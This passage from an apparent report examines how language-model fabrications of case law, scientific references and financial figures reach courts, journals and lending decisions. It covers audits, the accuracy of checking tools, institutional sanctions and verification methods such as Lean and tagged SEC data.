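| Jev | 30% | 26% |

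The generative models Demir tested were relatively cheap and ran with little or no reasoning, so the strongest models might do better. But even the most cautious model in the test picked a false holding in nearly a third of the cases where it should have declined.

In a test on 3,720 of the items, Gemini alone chose a wrong holding 18.4% of the time. When Demir accepted its answer only if pplx-decider agreed, the error rate fell to 9.4%, but the share of items sent to a person even though the right holding was among the choices rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

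The value of that trade depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than an unnecessary review. If it is $k$ times as bad, the errors per hundred items are equivalent to $18.4k + 3.0$ unnecessary reviews for Gemini alone and $9.4k + 12.7$ for the pair. The pair is better whenever $k$ is above about 1.08. A wrong citation that reaches a court is surely worse than that for a lawyer, so the check is worth having. But Demir knows of no measurement of $k$ in legal research and argues that the lawyer or firm should choose it, since the stakes differ between cases.

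### Fabricated cases in court

In 2023, P. Kevin Castel, a federal judge in New York, sanctioned two lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had invented. The fine was $5,000. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since compiled a public database of similar cases. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The people responsible mostly used chatbots, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (AFP, 2026).

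The database counts legal decisions that deal with fabricated material, so it misses fabrications that nobody noticed or that a court noticed but did not write about. It also covers the United States better than other countries because American court records are easier to search. The total does not give an error rate because nobody knows how many filings involved AI.

Quarterly cases fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of the decline may disappear as more decisions come to light. On 19 October the database held 1,264 cases from 2026, but by late November it held 1,273 from the first three quarters alone. Charlotin evidently adds some cases late.

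Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks the number of cases is small given how much people use AI. Demir cites contrary evidence from a benchmark by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in which invented citations did not consistently decline across eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release from mid-2024. But GPT-5.1 is a year old, and people may also have become better at checking. Fewer fabrications are known to have reached a court's written decision, but that could happen even if the models had not improved.

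The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases from 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling attributed to a senior judge. A barrister's tracker for the whole United Kingdom, described in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), reached 100 cases in October, but that count includes suspected cases.

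People who should know how to check sources sometimes repeat fabrications. The blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service cited a non-existent case in the High Court. The case apparently came from an AI-generated answer in an internet search, so a person can rely on a fabrication without using a chatbot.

### Sanctions and the duty to verify

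Courts punish unverified citations with fines, orders to pay the other side's costs, and referrals to the bodies that discipline lawyers. In 2025, a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over briefs that included invented quotations. It stressed that lawyers must personally read and verify every authority they cite. The same year, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who use AI have a professional duty to check its output against authoritative sources.

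Most of these duties are older than chatbots. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the legal claims. Newer and proposed rules are more specific. California requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt policies on its use, including how to deal with hallucinated output. Its State Bar has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. A proposed Texas rule would require anyone who signs a filing to represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

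Software can check only part of this. Hicks describes a free tool that compares citations with more than 18 million in a public database and flags any it can't find. It catches cases that don't exist, but not real cases that fail to support the argument or were later overturned. In October, 933 of the 2,203 cases in Charlotin's database, or 42%, involved a real authority cited for something it did not support. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described the same problem with AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis, including an answer about temporary insanity in Missouri citing a case that did not support it.

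*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (2026) describes a Delaware case in which a lawyer removed the quotation marks from fabricated quotations but left the false statements of law in the brief. No search for citations or quotations would have caught those statements.

### What a forecast would need in law

A lawyer can look up whether a case exists, so a formal account would be most useful if it could predict whether a real case supports the point it is cited for and is still good law. Even imperfect predictions would help a lawyer decide which citations to read first.

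The statistical account gives some guidance about where errors are likely. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found fabrication in 66.9% of the precedents that models mentioned, but in only 14.8% of the statutes. This difference fits the account if individual court decisions appear less often in training text than articles of a legal code, but the study did not measure how often either appears. The average for all precedents may understate the risk for a lawyer with an unusual case, who needs unusual precedents.

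The incentive account is the closest to one a lawyer can use. A model should cite the best candidate only if its probability $p$ of being right is above $k/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the penalty for an error. Suppose a lookup costs $50 of a lawyer's time and a wrong citation carries a one-in-ten risk of a $10,000 fine. The expected fine is $1,000, or 20 times the cost of the lookup, so $k$ is 20 and the threshold is about 95%. This calculation omits the harm to the client, which might raise the threshold considerably.

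The calculation requires an accurate $p$, and this premise fails. When a question with no correct holding was paired at random with one that had a correct holding, Demir's decision models gave "none" a higher probability on the first question 73% to 89% of the time. That is useful for ranking citations, but much too unreliable to justify leaving one unread. Demir's test also covers only one kind of missing authority. A model might correctly judge what a case decided without knowing that a later court had overturned it. Conformal methods could set a threshold with a guaranteed average error rate, but a lawyer is responsible for each citation.

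### Records that can settle the question

Fabrications are easier to detect in law than in medicine because much of what lawyers cite is public. An opposing lawyer has a reason to look for mistakes, and anyone can read a published judgment years later. When a clinical note contains an invented detail and the visit was not recorded, the only evidence of what happened may be the memories of a doctor who saw thirty patients that day and a patient who never read the note.

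The advantage disappears when a legal document describes facts instead of law. In one of the English cases, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for a statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that police officers should never prepare witness statements this way. In that case, someone could check the statement against the transcript. When a person asks a chatbot to write a statement from memory, there is no record to check it against, and a database of cases would not help.

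In medicine, a fabrication can also become part of the record that people use to check later answers. If a model invents a penicillin allergy and a doctor signs the note, the next model that summarises the patient's history will repeat the allergy from the record. A reviewer who compares that summary with the record will find no error.

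## Consequences in science and finance

A scientific paper is easier to check than a clinical note in one respect, because anyone can look up its references. This has let researchers count invented references across millions of papers.

### Counting invented references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers were published biomedical articles from PubMed Central and preprints (papers posted before peer review) from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. Some references to real works fail to match a database because of misprints or gaps in coverage. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured the rise in the share of unmatched references since before language models were widely used, and did not label any single reference as fabricated. If 1.0% had failed to match in 2021 and 1.4% in 2025, for example,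 they would estimate that 0.4% of references in 2025 were fabricated.

By August 2025, the excess of unmatched references was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. The four archives took in an estimated 146,932 fabricated references during 2025. The method cancels out constant errors, but anything besides fabrication that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. The excess was larger in fields where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44), which supports the explanation that language models caused it.

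A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, did identify individual references. It counted a reference as fabricated only if its identifying number did not match the work cited and no major database held the title (Badalova and Mayr, *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, 2026). It found 4,046 such references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Topaz put the system's accuracy at 91% in an interview with 林 (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 2026). If that is the share of flagged references that were really fabricated, about 360 of the 4,046 are false alarms. Practical Neurology notes that the audit did not estimate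 how many fabrications it missed.

The two audits give very different rates for the same archive. Topaz's *Lancet* audit found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. At about 50 references per paper, that is roughly 0.01% of references, while Zhao and colleagues' figure for a few months earlier is more than twenty times higher. The *Lancet* audit skipped more than 28 million references that had no identifying number, and invented references may be common among them. Zhao and colleagues' figure may include some real works. Both audits found a steep rise from mid-2024, which is better established than either rate.

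Estimates for machine learning conferences vary too. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading conference, contained at least two references that were probably fabricated. NeurIPS accepted more than 5,000 papers that year, which implies over 250 such papers. An earlier independent analysis found at least 53 papers with at least one such reference, according to the blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026).

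### False alarms

In January 2026, a preprint by H. Kemal İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 surveys of language-model research led to no existing work. In November, İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrected the figure to 0.14%. The first audit had extracted citations from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made genuine identifiers look invented. None of the 939 citations flagged as phantoms in that audit was fabricated.

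The new audit used the authors' source files and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references. Nine of them combined parts of real works. One gave the correct arXiv number of a real paper, Self-Refine, but with invented authors and an altered title, so looking up the number would have seemed to confirm the reference. An automated comparison of author names caught only two of the nine, and İlter had to read the entries to find the others.

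Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked the references by hand and found problems in 33, ranging from wrong authors to works that nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
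| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

False alarms matter more when fabrications are rare. Among 10,000 references with arXiv's fabrication rate of 0.39%, RefChecker would catch about 38 of the 39 fabrications at these detection and false-alarm rates. It would also flag about 5,000 sound references, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct.

Russinovich and colleagues built RefChecker and used it for their own audit, which found fabrication rates usually below 1% of references. Their false-alarm rate must therefore have been far lower than in this small test, but even a false-alarm rate of 0.5% could account for much of what they found. Some tests don't measure false alarms at all. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that flagged 94 of 100 known fabrications, but the test included no genuine references, so a tool that flagged everything would have scored higher.

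Checking by hand removes most false alarms but takes a lot of work. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) examined 464 suspicious references in computing-education papers and confirmed 30 as fabricated. At the field's SIGCSE technical symposium, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

### How an invented reference spreads

Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication, and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions.

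Google Scholar creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists, so an invented title can get an entry once a paper cites it. A second author who finds the entry may take it as confirmation that the work exists and cite it too. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Their method accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title, so their count would miss fabrications that had spread that widely.

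Fabricated references in review articles can affect medical practice, because guideline writers rely on these reviews. Topaz found 16.7 fabricated references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, although reviews also have longer reference lists. At the time of the audit, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted. Developers also train new models on these archives. If a model later repeats one of the invented titles, it is copying an error from its training text, and the singleton bound does not cover such errors.

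### What conferences, journals and arXiv now do

Several conference organisers now reject papers over invented references, but only after people have confirmed that the references are invented. ICLR (2026), a machine learning conference, ran an automated check on its submissions and acknowledges that it had a significant false positive rate. For example, the check flagged references to foreign papers when authors had translated the titles into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged submission, and the conference rejected every one with a confirmed fabrication, subject to appeal. ACL, a conference on language processing, rejected over 100 papers in 2026 that it had already accepted. Their authors must go through the normal resubmission process.

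ICML, another machine learning conference, is more lenient. It asks area chairs, who oversee the reviews, to report a paper that has two hallucinated references, or one along with other signs of careless AI use. If a paper has one hallucinated reference and no other such signs, they only alert the authors. A reference counts as hallucinated if no document has a similar title, if the author list includes people who did not write the work, or if the venue does not seem to exist. An author list swapped with that of another paper does not count, because reference-formatting software often causes this. Russinovich and colleagues, by contrast, count any substantial mismatch in authors.

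These differences affect which checking tool looks best. *HALLMARK* (2026) describes a re-scoring of 20 tool configurations that counted it as a false accusation when a tool flagged a citation with wrong details but the cited work could be found. Sixteen configurations changed rank, and a different one came first.

Under its policy, NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication if the authors used a model's references without checking them. Since May 2026, authors have risked a one-year ban from arXiv if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked model output, such as invented references (CERN Courier, 2026). After the ban, a reputable venue must accept an author's work before arXiv will post it, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026)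 welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

Journals generally hold authors responsible for fabrications and retract papers after publication. *谁的锅？*, from the Chinese outlet 知识分子 (2026), reports that *PNAS* retracted a commentary on the ageing brain in July 2026. The authors had asked Microsoft's Copilot to turn PubMed identification numbers into formatted references, and most of the dozen or so references in the article matched no work in public databases. The task did not need a language model, because PubMed returns the correct reference for each number.

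### Why the invented authors are often famous

Zhao and colleagues found that when fabricated references named real people as authors, they had published 68.8% more papers than the people named in comparable genuine references. Under the internal-circuit account, a familiar name can switch off a model's refusal, as in Anthropic's experiments with Claude 3.5 Haiku. If so, fabricated references should tend to name famous people, which would explain this finding.

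The statistical account makes a similar prediction more simply, because famous names are common in training text, so a text predictor will produce them often. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites work by Algaba and colleagues, who had GPT-4o suggest 274,000 references from memory. Only 40–50% existed, and about 90% of those were among the most-cited tenth of papers in their fields. Poor recall of less-cited works would explain both results. Researchers could distinguish between the accounts by asking a model for papers by famous and obscure people and recording how often it declines to answer and how often it is wrong.

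Checking whether a particular reference exists requires neither account. A person can search for the title and compare the authors in a minute or two, whatever the model's confidence. Checking whether the work supports the claim requires reading it. Zhao and colleagues consider real references that don't support the claim more common and harder to detect than invented ones.

### Invented data and checked proofs

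No database records whether a laboratory ran the experiment that a paper describes. CERN Courier mentions submissions in which a model had left a comment telling the author to fill in the real numbers. If an author deleted that comment but kept the made-up numbers, arXiv would have no record to check them against.

Arithmetic can expose some invented results. If 20 people answer a question on a scale of whole numbers from 1 to 5, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 is impossible. Nick Brown and James Heathers based their GRIM test on this idea. But with 20 people, one in five averages invented at random to two decimal places would pass. Stronger evidence requires the raw data, laboratory records or a repeat of the experiment. Predicting when a model will fabricate would be most valuable here, but the formal accounts provide little help. The internal-circuit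 account, for instance, was tested on short questions about names and facts, not on invented measurements.

Mathematics has a much stronger check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a statement and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from definitions, axioms and results already proved. If a model relies on a theorem it has invented, Lean reports an error because its library has no theorem of that name. If the model infers that a number is odd because it is prime, the step fails because 2 is prime and even. The model may fabricate a thousand bad proofs before it finds a good one, but they use only computing time, and no one needs to predict which attempts are false.

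Lean's kernel cannot check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, Lean's main library defines division by zero as zero, so Lean will accept a proof that 1/0 = 0. Someone still has to read the statement and its definitions and make sure the proof does not add axioms of its own. This usually takes far less work than checking a long proof by hand.

### Tests on company filings

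Finance offers a similar check for some answers, because listed companies publish their accounts. *FinGround* (2026) gives examples of three errors a model can still make when it answers questions about them, and recommends a different check for each. The first is a wrong figure, such as revenue of $42.3 billion when the filing has $38.7 billion, and the check is to compare the figure with the table. The second is a wrong calculation, such as growth of 15% when the figures give 8%, and the check is to redo the arithmetic. The third is an invented source, such as a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, and the check is to look up the rule.

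*FAITH* (2025) describes a test built from the annual reports of companies in the S&P 500 share index. It separates looking up a figure from three kinds of calculation: comparing one item across years, combining two items (as in a profit margin), and combining several. This shows whether a model misreads tables or calculates badly. The paper warns that fabrication in complex reasoning could have large effects on investment decisions even at a rate of 10–20%, which is an illustrative range rather than a measured result.

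PHANTOM, another 2025 test, asks whether a model can detect a false answer to a question about an SEC filing. It uses passages of about 500 tokens from four types of filing, as well as longer contexts. Detection worsened as the context grew, but training a small model on similar examples improved it substantially, according to *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026). Misrepresentation of the filing made up 81.3% of the errors in PHANTOM's own breakdown. A good score on PHANTOM is therefore weak evidence that a model can detect rarer errors, such as attributing one company's result to another.

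FinanceBench, from 2023, has more than 10,000 questions about SEC filings. Its often-quoted finding that GPT-4-Turbo with a search system failed on 81% of a sample of 150 questions needs careful reading, because most of those failures were refusals rather than false answers, and the model is long out of date. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) notes that GPT-4-Turbo's results also varied with how it received the documents. A bank choosing a model today would need new figures, with wrong numbers, wrong calculations, invented sources and refusals counted separately.

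### One misread figure

Suppose a bank lends only to companies whose interest coverage, the ratio of operating profit to interest payments, is at least 3. A company's filing reports an operating profit of $96 million this year and $132 million last year, with interest payments of $40 million in both years. The correct ratio uses this year's profit and is 96/40, or 2.4, so the bank should refuse the loan.

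| What the model does | Operating profit | Interest | Coverage | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers correctly | 96 | 40 | 2.4 | Refuse |
| Reads last year's column | 132 | 40 | 3.3 | Lend |
| Divides wrongly | 96 | 40 | 3.2 | Lend |
| Invents a bank policy with a minimum of 2.0 | 96 | 40 | 2.4 | Lend |

All three errors lead to the same bad loan. The bank can catch the wrong division with a spreadsheet and the invented policy by checking its rulebook. The misread figure is harder to catch, because the division is right and 132 appears in the filing. A check that only searches the document for the number would pass it, much as looking up an arXiv number would pass İlter's false Self-Refine reference. The check has to confirm that the number is for the right company, item and year.

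The SEC requires US companies to tag each figure in their financial statements with its item and period in machine-readable form. A program can therefore compare a model's figure with the tagged one without estimating how likely the model is to be wrong. Such checks are most useful in long reports, where even a low error rate per figure makes at least one mistake likely.

Explanations in a filing have no tags. If someone asks why profit fell, the filing may give several reasons or none, and a model can make up a plausible one. The internal-circuit account is the most relevant here, because the model ought to decline when the document lacks the answer. Nguyen and colleagues trained a policy to choose whether to answer or decline, but it was wrong about a quarter of the time on questions that came with a passage. That error rate is too high for a lending decision, though the policy might help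 an analyst decide which answers to check first.

The incentive account also applies, because a bank can estimate the cost of a bad loan and set the confidence threshold accordingly. The statistical account matters mainly when a model answers from memory, because a small company's financial statements may appear only a few times in its training text. Giving the model the filing largely removes that problem, but the model may still misread it. The decline in detection over long contexts loosely resembles the loss of attention in the tipping-point account, but PHANTOM tests how well models judge answers, not when their own output becomes false.

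### Regulators and documented losses

Financial regulators mostly apply existing rules to AI output. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told its members in 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Its 2026 oversight report lists hallucination as a risk and gives misinterpreted regulations and inaccurate client or market data as examples. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. In 2023, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned that a bank could break the law if its chatbot gave customers inaccurate information.

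Enforcement has concentrated on firms' false claims about their use of AI rather than on output invented by a model. In 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for misleading clients about what their technology did.

The clearest documented cost comes from consulting. In 2025, Deloitte Australia refunded part of a fee of about A$440,000 after its report for the government was found to contain invented references and a made-up quotation from a court judgment. KPMG, another big accounting firm, also published a report on AI that contained fabrications, according to *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, 2026). Both firms audit company accounts, which largely involves checking figures against their sources.
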